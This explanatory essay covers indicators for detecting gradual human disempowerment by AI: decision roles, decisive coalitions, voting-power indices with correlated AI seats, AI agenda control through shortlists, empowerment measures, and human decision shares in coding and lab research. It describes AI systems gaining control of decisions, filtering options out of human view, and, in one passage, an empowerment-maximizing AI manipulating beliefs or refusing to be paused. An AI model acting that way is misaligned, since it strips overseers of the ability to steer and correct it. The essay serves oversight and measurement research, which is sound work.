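# Measurable indicators that separate loss of human agency from ordinary structural change

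## Why job statistics alone cannot show a loss of agency

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and contrasted it with the more familiar story of a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. In this account, firms, ministries and private people hand over one task after another because the machine is cheaper or better at it, until the humans still involved no longer control the result.

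Loss of human agency is too broad to count directly, so detecting it requires indicators, which are regularly collected statistics that people read as signs of it. The obvious candidates are figures that governments already publish about work: employment, wages, output, and the labor share, which is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, including an estimate for the self-employed. All of these can change a lot when machines take over work, but they can change in the same way whether people are losing agency or the economy is going through ordinary structural change.

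### Two explanations for one set of figures

Suppose a country's insurers halve their claims staff over five years while settling more claims. This could be structural change, meaning that workers and output move between tasks, occupations and industries while people still make the decisions. The claims handlers become electricians or care managers, and somebody at the insurers still decides which claims to pay. It could also be a loss of human agency, where agency means people's practical ability, alone or through institutions, to set goals, make consequential decisions and reverse them. In that case, the claims handlers may still find new jobs, but nobody at the insurers decides which claims to pay or could in practice overturn those decisions. Headcount, output and wages might be identical in both cases.

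Other papers make a similar distinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines human control as humanity's collective capacity to set and revise goals for the future. It argues that people can lose this capacity through an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them. Such a loss is hard to identify in statistics because no single delegation looks like the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates influence from prosperity, arguing that people could stay numerous and well off while permanently losing any meaningful say in where civilization goes. It scores effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that the score does not show how influence is spread among people or which decisions anyone can still contest.

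A single number for a whole society is not much use for counting losses of agency, and a smaller unit, the decision role, works better. A decision role is a position whose holder can change the outcome of a consequential choice. Where a group decides, as in a parliament, the power lies with a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter. One job can contain several decision roles or none. A loan officer who may refuse a loan holds one. If a software score settles the matter and the officer only reads it out to the customer, the officer keeps the job but loses that decision role. A labor force survey records whether people worked, for how long and in what occupation, so it can show the loss of a job but not the loss of a decision role.

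People have kept their offices after losing the powers that came with them. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' could still kill democracy*, Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of kings, who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with very little room to maneuver. A count of reigning kings would not have shown this change. The comparison is limited, though, because the kings' powers went to other humans, in the form of ministers and parliaments.

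### Why participation might matter

Kulveit and colleagues argue that it matters who decides, even when a machine decides well, because human participation helps keep institutions serving people. People influence institutions explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because institutions run on human labor and thought and cannot neglect the people who supply them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and by the paper's figures labor has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy is mostly humans producing things for other humans. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and human police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit pressure may do more than elections to keep institutions in line, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without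 it.

Krueger, another co-author, puts the point more bluntly in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*: "Companies and governments don't intrinsically care about you." They pursue profit, GDP or national security, and the best ways to achieve these currently happen to involve humans. Once AI becomes the better option, the implicit pressure disappears. Explicit pressure also weakens, because a strike by workers nobody needs costs the employer nothing, and people without earnings have little to spend or withhold.

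The argument depends mainly on two premises, one of which is that AI differs from earlier machinery. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones; a calculator still needed somebody who knew what to calculate. According to the paper, AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work, including deciding what to calculate. If this is wrong and new human roles keep appearing, the argument fails and structural change is the right description.

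The other premise is that institutions stay responsive because they depend on people. The paper's closest real-world evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and tends to answer less to its citizens because it needs less from them. This evidence is only suggestive. Norway found oil and stayed democratic, but it also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so its case doesn't settle the question. Davidson (2025) accepts a version of the premise for culture in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper: cultural evolution has so far been limited to forms that leave humans economically productive, and that limit disappears once AI makes their labor obsolete.

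The scenario that the paper calls relative disempowerment is the most relevant part of its argument for anyone choosing indicators. In this scenario, the labor share drifts toward zero, but people live comfortably on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. GDP grows quickly. Parliaments still sit and politicians still nominally decide, while AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. Household income could stay high throughout, and could even rise because of a change that weakens agency further. If a government hands out AI-generated wealth and no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, it gains leverage over them and has less reason to listen to them.

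Job statistics may also change too late to warn of a loss of agency. Economists distinguish leading indicators, which move before the change they help reveal, from lagging indicators, which move after it. For example, building permits lead construction, while unemployment usually lags a recession. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that still need humans falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages first rise, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The model is an illustration and its results depend on its assumptions, but it shows how wage data could look reassuring for most of the transition. A late signal would matter less if people could always take back control of decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment by two conditions,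 the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. An indicator that moves only after both conditions hold comes too late to help people prevent or reverse the loss.

### What the paper proposes to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators other than job statistics. For the economy, they want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the scale of AI spending that no human supervises, and how wealth is distributed between AI-heavy and human-centered industries. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by humans, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how well AI models can persuade people or invent ideologies in tests. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity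 of legislation (as a proxy for whether humans can follow it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They would also watch for feedback between these domains, for instance through AI's part in lobbying.

This is a research agenda without baseline figures or warning levels, and its items measure different kinds of things. The items on corporate decisions and the effect of democratic procedures concern who makes decisions. The AI share of GDP and the proportion of AI-made content measure how much AI is in use, which does not by itself show a loss of agency. One of the agenda's open questions is how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

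### The objection to counting adoption

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that many proposals for tracking disempowerment fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody uses AI to write all of their code, it doesn't follow that anybody has lost power in an important sense, and plenty of people would welcome the free labor. The share of code written by AI could reach 100% while programmers get exactly the software they want, sooner.

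The objection to adoption figures seems right, and it also applies to counts of human decisions. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, recalls the research that followed Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which found that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some domains. A hospital that hands a diagnosis to a better predictor has fewer human decisions and perhaps healthier patients. If its doctors can withdraw the arrangement next year, they have arguably used their agency by delegating. Collins also notes that competition could push companies and states to delegate until humans are out of the loop entirely. So a fall in human decisions isn't a harm in itself, but it becomes one when nobody can steer or undo the delegation.

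Low adoption of AI in a sector nearly rules out a loss of agency to AI there, because AI can hardly have displaced anyone's decisions where hardly anyone uses it. High adoption only helps identify which sectors to investigate. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given sector, asking whether they feel disempowered, checking whether they can predict what the system will do, and testing for rubber-stamping by sending a human overseer cases that ought to be flagged and seeing whether the overseer flags them. Self-reports are the weakest of these measures, because people who have stopped making decisions may not have noticed.

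*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's AI chat service, by whether the exchange risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Two people who use the service equally often can fall into different categories, a difference that usage counts can't show. But the paper classifies individual conversations, and it describes gradual disempowerment as something more permanent and structural. It still links the two, arguing that if teams of humans and AI outcompete humans working alone, and the values in the teams' output drift from what people would have chosen, important work will drift from those choices too.

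### A farm worker, a programmer and an official

When farm workers moved to factories, agricultural employment fell, industrial employment rose and whole districts emptied. The move may well have been a loss for the individual, particularly for a smallholder who used to decide what to plant and now answered to a foreman. But the foreman, the owner and the legislators who wrote the factory laws were all human, and the workers could bargain because the factory needed them. Decisions moved from some people to others, so this was structural change, however painful, and not a loss of human agency. An indicator based on employment alone would have wrongly signalled such a loss for decades.

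Now take a programmer who used to write code and now directs AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. She decides what the software should do, reads what comes back, and throws some of it away. Compare her with a permit official whose system proposes a ruling on each application, and who signs every one. That is nominal approval, a human sign-off that would almost never change the outcome. With invented but unremarkable numbers, their records might look like this:

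| | Programmer | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | one full-time post | one full-time post |
| Output per month | 200 finished items | 200 finished items |
| Items that AI drafted | 200 | 200 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 0 |

Employment, output and AI use are identical in both cases. Only the bottom row differs, and no statistical office collects that data. The programmer can also end up in the official's position without any change in the upper rows if she gets busy and stops reading what the agents send her.

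The official's case isn't necessarily a loss of agency either. If the permits follow a fixed formula that elected legislators wrote and can rewrite, the official may never have made the decisions, and the legislators are the people whose control matters. The case is alarming if a human used to weigh each application, the system now does so, and no one higher up has taken over the choice.

### Four questions to put to any indicator

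1. Does it track decisions? Employment and AI use would both fail on the programmer and the official. An indicator passes if it would come out differently for those two people, or at least if somebody can spell out the steps that lead from the figure to who settles what.

2. Does it move early? A figure that shifts only after an organization has lost the staff and knowledge to take its decisions back can confirm the loss, but it gives no one time to act.

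3. Has it moved before without harm? A false alarm is an indicator passing its warning level when the feared change is not happening, and farm employment would have produced a very long one. A poor record of past predictions should lower anyone's confidence in a signal. It can't reduce it to zero, because the hypothesis holds that AI breaks the pattern which made earlier alarms false.

4. Can it be measured? Employment figures arrive on a regular schedule, while the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make depends on what counts as "major" and "mostly", and on records that firms keep to themselves. Firms would also have reason to flatter the number. If a regulator starts counting human signatures, signatures are cheap to supply.

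## Formal measures of who holds decision power

Sending planted errors to a permit official shows whether that one official still decides anything. Group decisions are harder to check, because a board member can read every file closely and still never affect a result. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure power in groups that include machines. Both work at RAND, an American policy research institute. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

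### Decisive coalitions

The model describes a decision in terms of the groups that could settle it, which it calls decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is minimal if it could no longer settle the decision after losing any one of its members. On a five-member board that decides by majority, every group of three is a minimal decisive coalition, because any three members can settle a matter and no two can. A group of four is decisive but not minimal, because it could lose a member and still have a majority.

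Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, which groups can settle which choices), the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can change these measures. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer humans in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement makes AI systems members of the groups that decide. Agenda control gives AI systems power over which options reach whoever decides, even if they have no vote.

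The board of five has ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over its seats one at a time, the ten minimal coalitions divide up like this:

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the humans can still decide a matter alone, but only if all three agree. With three AI seats, the AIs can decide alone whenever they all agree, and the two remaining humans need an AI's vote to pass or block anything.

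The all-human column gives early warning, because its count falls almost to zero before the AIs have a majority. It could also give a false alarm. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, but that AI has only one vote in five, and any three of the four humans can outvote it.

Coalition size is three in every row, so it would show no change on this board. It does change when humans lose their votes. If the board shrinks from five humans to three, a minimal coalition needs only two members, and if it shrinks to one human, that person decides alone. Composition would stay entirely human, even though most of the people would have lost their say by then.

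Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In most organizations, by contrast, different groups make different decisions. One committee sets the budget, for example, and another hires. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why this end state might be permanent. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly.

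Taken literally, the formal condition also covers cases without AI. A human dictator meets it, and so does a board of five humans that can act only unanimously, because its only minimal coalition is the whole board. Anyone using the end state as a warning would therefore have to check who is in the last coalition and whether anyone outside it can change the rules.

### Control without a vote

The table doesn't cover agenda control. Suppose all five board members are human and must pick one of three sites for a clinic. Two members rank the sites A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. An AI assistant studies the sites and sends the board a shortlist of two.

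If the assistant leaves out site C, A beats B by three votes to two. If it leaves out A, B beats C four to one, and if it leaves out B, C beats A three to two. The assistant can therefore make any of the three sites win by choosing which one to omit, even though humans cast every vote and all ten minimal winning coalitions consist only of humans.

This example depends on a pattern of disagreement called a cycle, which political scientists have found to be fairly rare in elections. If one site would beat both of the others, a shortlist can defeat it only by leaving it out. A board that knows the area may ask why that site is missing, but nobody will ask if the board learns about sites only through the assistant. In the interview, Boudreaux likewise calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people would not know about the options an AI had excluded.

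Chairs and civil servants have long had some power to decide which options reach a vote, so a machine-made shortlist isn't a loss of agency by itself. It matters whether a human set the criteria and can see what the system discarded. A test for loss of agency would have to examine the rejected options as well as the votes.

### How often a vote makes a difference

Coalition counts show who could settle a matter by agreeing, but not how often a single vote changes the result. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, captures this. A voter is pivotal if switching her vote would switch the outcome. The index counts how often each voter is pivotal across all possible combinations of votes, and each voter's score is her share of the total count.

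On the board of five, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, or 37.5%. This is the same for all five members, so each holds 20% of the power, and two AIs that vote independently hold 40% between them.

Now suppose both AI seats run the same model and always vote the same way. They then act as one voter with two votes, B, alongside three humans, X, Y and Z. A proposal still needs three votes, which leaves eight winning combinations:

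| Voting yes | Votes | Pivotal voters |
|---|---|---|
| B, X | 3 | B, X |
| B, Y | 3 | B, Y |
| B, Z | 3 | B, Z |
| B, X, Y | 4 | B |
| B, X, Z | 4 | B |
| B, Y, Z | 4 | B |
| X, Y, Z | 3 | X, Y, Z |
| B, X, Y, Z | 5 | none |

B is pivotal six times and each of the three humans twice, for a total of twelve. The AI pair therefore holds 50% of the power, although it still has two of the five seats. Each human's vote is now pivotal in 25% of cases, down from 37.5%. The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts the orders in which voters could join a winning side, also gives the pair 50%.

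The difference is larger with three AI seats. Three independent AIs together hold 60% of the power, and each human still holds 20%. Three copies of one model hold all of it because they always form a majority, so no human vote can change a result. Both boards have the same row in the seat table.

Two AIs may also agree often but not always. If they agree in a fraction *q* of cases and the humans vote independently, each human is pivotal in 0.5 − 0.25*q* of cases. When the AIs split, a human's vote matters if the other two humans also split, which happens half the time. When the AIs agree, it matters only if both other humans oppose them, which happens a quarter of the time. At 90% agreement, each human is pivotal in 27.5% of cases, close to the 25% for identical models.

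*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) calculates how blocs change voting power on a committee of nine. Without blocs, each member is pivotal with probability 0.273. If three members agree to cast all their votes for whatever the majority of the three prefers, an outsider's probability falls to 0.156. A bloc of five reduces it to zero. Gelman's blocs form by agreement, and outsiders can respond by forming their own. Copies of a model don't need an agreement to vote together. The three humans on the board of five could form their own bloc and win every vote, but they would have to notice the copies' bloc and organize against it.

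The index's main weakness is its assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that power indices depend on a statistical model of how people vote, even though they look like pure mathematics. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it. Under that model, a vote is about 10 times less likely to be decisive when the electorate is 100 times larger, but in the election data it was closer to 100 times less likely.

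*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* presents experimental evidence on the other side. People bargained over blocks of votes in supervised chat rooms, a setting designed to remove most political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices matched the power that the blocks gave their holders. The two findings are compatible because the experiment removed much of what makes real votes correlated. A Banzhaf figure seems to be a fair description of the power that a set of rules gives out, but a poor prediction of who will be pivotal in a particular vote.

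### Counting what a person can bring about

Many important choices involve no vote, such as a patient choosing a treatment or a manager choosing a supplier. Researchers have measures for these choices based on the outcomes a person can bring about, and voting is a special case. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) notes that, in a choice between two outcomes, a voter is decisive exactly when she can bring about either one, given how everyone else has voted.

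Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate their measure, which they write as POWER, one draws a goal at random, works out how well an agent could do at it by acting perfectly, and averages over many draws. For an agent in situation *s*, it is the average over goals *R* of

(1 − γ)/γ × (V*(s) − R(s))

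where V*(s) is the best total reward the agent can obtain under that goal and R(s) is the reward for simply starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for a starting point the agent didn't choose, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a small example from the paper, each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end has one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. An agent who can choose between two lasting outcomes takes the better one, worth 2/3 on average. By the same arithmetic, a third option would raise the average to 3/4.

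These values depend on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if every goal favors the dead end, the dead end gets the highest POWER. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects the measure partly for this reason and partly because it doesn't separate control over outcomes from luck in getting good ones. A locked but very comfortable room, worth 0.9 under almost any goal, would score 0.9, higher than the free choice between two average outcomes. This is a serious flaw in an indicator of disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of relative disempowerment describes people who live comfortably but have no say.

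Information-theoretic empowerment avoids this problem by leaving goals out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) defines it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future states, which measures how strongly a person's actions could determine what happens next. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events the person can produce (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026). A person who can produce eight has three bits of empowerment, and losing half of them removes one bit.

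One person's score is weak evidence of a group's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* finds that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence by helping its user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments. An indicator that averaged only over AI users could rise while many people lost influence.

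### The remote control with unlabeled buttons

Empowerment and POWER both count options that people may not know how to use. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without saying what the buttons do. Her empowerment would be enormous because each button has a different effect. Her POWER would also be high because it is calculated for an agent that acts perfectly. But she could get what she wanted only by luck.

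She could learn by pressing buttons if mistakes did little harm and the buttons kept their functions. The objection is stronger where a wrong press can't be undone, or where the system changes faster than its user can learn it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove similar formal results. In one of their environments, a robot can let a person operate either a panel of seven switches, which can achieve none of her four goals, or a set of controls that can achieve all four. Over three steps, the panel gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the controls give her 3.7, so a robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the panel.

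Evidence that outcomes depend on what people want isn't enough to show that people are in control. For example, a person might have two possible goals and get the one she wants 90% of the time. If someone then swaps the controls, so that trying for either goal produces what trying for the other used to, she never gets what she wants. Yet an observer watching the outcomes still learns exactly as much about her intentions as before.

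A better measure would depend on whether the person can reach her goals, given what she knows. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes one that accounts for what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. To compute the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, one lists possible goals and estimates the probability that the person would attain each one if she tried. With 1,000 unlabeled buttons for 1,000 goals, each probability is about one in a thousand, and the remote adds almost nothing to her measured power. The drawback is that somebody has to write the list of goals and model how the person would behave.

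The measure also carries risks if an AI system pursues it as a goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, list possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. These risks are smaller if only observers use the measure, as an indicator.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people get the outcome they were pursuing with how often they would have got it by chance. If a service handles four kinds of request and each outcome satisfies just one of them, chance gives 25%. A success rate of 90% would then mean that users are steering the result, while a rate near 25% would mean that their requests make no difference. Ordinary logs could supply this statistic, but only if they record what each person wanted, and the figures would still leave out customers who wanted something the service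 doesn't offer.

### What an organization would have to know

Voting power is easiest to calculate where the rules are written down. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies the Banzhaf index to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, whose members have known voting weights. Even with written rules, the calculation can be wrong. When John Banzhaf introduced his index in 1965, he calculated that three of the six seats on a New York county board had no power, because any two of the other three could reach the 16 votes he took as the threshold. The board apparently required 19 votes, and at that threshold the smaller seats could sometimes change the outcome.

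*Voting Power*, a survey of the field, names a comprehensive list of the relevant decision makers as the first thing such a model needs. AI makes that list hard to draw up. A bank's credit committee might officially have five members, all human, two of whom always follow the same AI system's recommendation. In practice those two are a bloc with 50% of the power, but an official count would find that all ten coalitions are entirely human. Counting the system as a member would measure power more accurately, but only someone who already knew how the two members vote would think to do that.

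The same difficulty affects arrangements designed to keep humans involved. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, 2026) describes a rule under which a human and an AI judge a case independently and a second human breaks any tie. This amounts to majority rule among three, so the AI can't decide a case alone. Across six datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three humans and cost 28–44% less. But it depends on independent judgments. If the first human copies the AI's answer, there is no tie for the second human to break, and the AI has decided the case.

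Correlation between AI systems is harder still to establish. A company may buy tools from two vendors without knowing that both run on the same underlying model. Agreement between the tools doesn't prove that they share a model, since two competent judges will also agree when the evidence is clear. An auditor would learn more from cases on which experienced people disagree. If the two tools still give the same answer nearly every time, a Banzhaf calculation should probably treat them as one voter. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes indices for blocs fixed in advance, which could be applied once the blocs are identified.

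POWER and empowerment require more information, because they depend on what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Organizations record what they did but seldom which alternatives were feasible, and a log of approvals doesn't show whether a refusal would have changed anything. Override rates provide a little of this information, but only for options that reached the reviewer.

Controlled tests can provide some of the information missing from the records. Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that measure when AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions or shape which alternatives reach them. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. In such a test, the auditor sets the voting rule and knows which model occupies each seat. She can give a board the same set of closed cases twice, reverse the AI's recommendation the second time,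 and count how many decisions change.

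## The share of decisions made by humans

A controlled test covers one board at a time. Following a whole company or country requires a figure from ordinary records, and the most direct candidate is the share of decisions that humans make. Kulveit and colleagues propose an equivalent measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. In principle, either measure can change before anyone loses a job.

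As a fraction, it is

human share = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where *i* runs over the decisions in some set, such as a lender's loan applications in a year. The score hᵢ is 1 if a human chose the outcome, 0 if a system chose it, and something in between if they shared the work. The weight wᵢ sets how much each decision counts. With equal weights and no sharing, the formula reduces to the number of human decisions divided by the number of all decisions.

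A human makes a decision if they choose the outcome, whoever signs it. Records mostly show who signed, and some sign-offs are nominal, so a share computed from them probably overstates the human part. Even with better records, somebody has to choose which decisions to count, how to weight them and how to score them, and each choice can move the result by tens of percentage points while nothing in the organization changes.

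### What counts as one decision

Suppose a lender's credit committee adopts a rule to approve anyone whose income is at least three times the repayments. Over the next year, software applies the rule to 10,000 applications. The human share of decisions is zero if we count each application as a decision, but 100% if we count only the adoption of the rule.

Both answers are defensible, depending on the purpose. The first matters to an applicant who wants a person to hear her case, and the second to a regulator who wants to know who runs the lending policy. Combining the two counts gives one human decision in 10,001, which helps neither of them.

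The following January, an AI system drafts a new rule and the committee approves it without scrutiny. The human share of decisions on applications stays at zero, while the human share of decisions on rules drops from 100% to zero. A lender that publishes only the figure for applications would therefore report no change in the year its committee stopped deciding lending policy. This is the most serious weakness of counting individual cases, which are also the easiest for organizations to log.

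### Weighting by stakes

A plain count gives a change to a credit-card limit the same weight as a factory loan. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions in a month. Software makes 990 of them, each changing a card limit by about $500, and people make the other 10, each on a loan of about $1 million. The human share is 1% by count but about 95% by money, because the ten loans total $10 million and the card-limit changes total $495,000.

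However, money is a poor measure of stakes. A $500 limit can matter more to a household than a $1 million loan to a large company. The 990 small decisions also aren't separate if one model makes them all, because an error in the model would affect every customer in the same way. Weighting each decision by its size would then understate how much the software controls.

People seem to delegate important matters as well as trivial ones, so weights matter more than they would if people delegated only the trivial ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. Delegating a consequential task doesn't always mean delegating a consequential decision, since someone who asks for a draft of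 a legal letter may still decide whether to send it. Still, the finding makes it hard to dismiss a falling human share on the grounds that machines handle only minor matters.

### Scoring shared work

Most work with AI falls somewhere between a human decision and a machine decision, so the score needs intermediate values. The 0-to-5 scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, could supply them. The paper divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one.

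| Rating | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
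| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are ranks, and averaging them can hide large differences between laboratories. Suppose they are converted to scores in the obvious way, with even spacing, so that a 0 means humans have 100% of the task, a 3 means 40% and a 5 means none. A laboratory where all ten tasks rate a 3 then has the same human share, 40%, as one where five tasks rate a 5 and five rate a 1. Yet people make the decisions in every task at the first laboratory and have no part in half the tasks at the second. Publishing the number of tasks at each rating avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

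The step from 3 to 4, where the human stops making decisions along the way and starts approving results, probably matters most for agency. A 4 is also the most ambiguous rating, because it would apply both to the programmer who throws away much of what her agents send her and to the permit official who signs everything. Epoch AI designed the scale to describe how people and machines divide the labor, so a separate test is needed to find out whether the approval is real.

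Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the list of tasks also involves judgment. Its creators split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times, and they went into finer detail on tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. That makes sense for forecasting, but a simple count of tasks will give extra weight to whatever the list divides most finely. The list may also go out of date. AI systems that can share information in other ways may never need to write a memo summarizing their results, so that task could disappear without any human or machine taking it over.

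### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions when people work with an AI agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's instructions.

An AI classifier reads each session's transcript and lists every meaningful decision. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then credits each one to the user or to Claude. This gives the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions for each session.

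On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. If every user matched this average, they would be more like the programmer who directs her agents than the official who signs whatever arrives.

Merging the planning and execution shares into one number would be a mistake, because the human share would then look smaller whenever the machine's work was described in finer detail. A session with 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions would have 9 human decisions out of 20, or 45%. If the classifier split the same coding into 90 execution decisions, the human share would be 25 out of 100, even though nobody's role had changed.

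The study also has evidence that people can delegate execution and still be in control. Claude takes about 12 actions per prompt from users the classifier rates as experts, and about 5 per prompt from novices. Novices' sessions reach "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who understand the problem best delegate more per instruction and more often get what they wanted, which is the opposite of what one would expect if delegation by itself meant a loss of control.

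That evidence is weaker than it looks, because models rate both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is that the user corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects the user, and one sign of success is that the user says the task succeeded. A person who writes clear, explicit messages could score higher on both without knowing more or achieving more.

The decision shares also depend on a model's reading of the sessions, and here the model belongs to the company whose product is under study. Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that one classifier labeled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. Such records can't confirm who made a decision. Human readers might be able to, but Anthropic warns that people may not label such long, complicated sessions reliably enough to provide a standard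 for checking the classifiers. The study also has no data on whether anyone used the code afterwards.

The study's most important limit for measuring agency is that it leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and no person takes part in the exchange. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all planning decisions happen in such runs and that people make 10% of the decisions there. The overall human share of planning would then be 40%, rather than the 70% for interactive sessions. The interactive share could also stay at 70% for years while work moved steadily to non-interactive runs, and the study's measure would not show the resulting decline in the overall share.

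Dividing decisions into planning and execution also doesn't separate the important ones from the unimportant ones. Choosing which command to run is execution, and one command can delete a company's customer records.

### What AI laboratories report about their own research

AI companies are good places to look for an early change in the human share, since they adopt their own tools first and keep detailed logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes metrics for AI companies to publish and gives Anthropic's own values for them. One metric is the share of a company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

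"Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises, which is almost identical to Epoch AI's definition of a rating of 4. People were still involved in the 26% of work in this category, but they had moved from making the decisions to approving the results, which makes authorship unclear. The share rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, a fast increase that would justify checking how carefully people review what Claude produces.

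The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. Time is a convenient weight, but it can understate the importance of decisions. Choosing which of two models to release may take an afternoon, while writing the code behind them took months, so the coding would dominate the index. If the weights come from the hours people spend now, a task that AI takes over completely would drop out, and the index would not count that handover.

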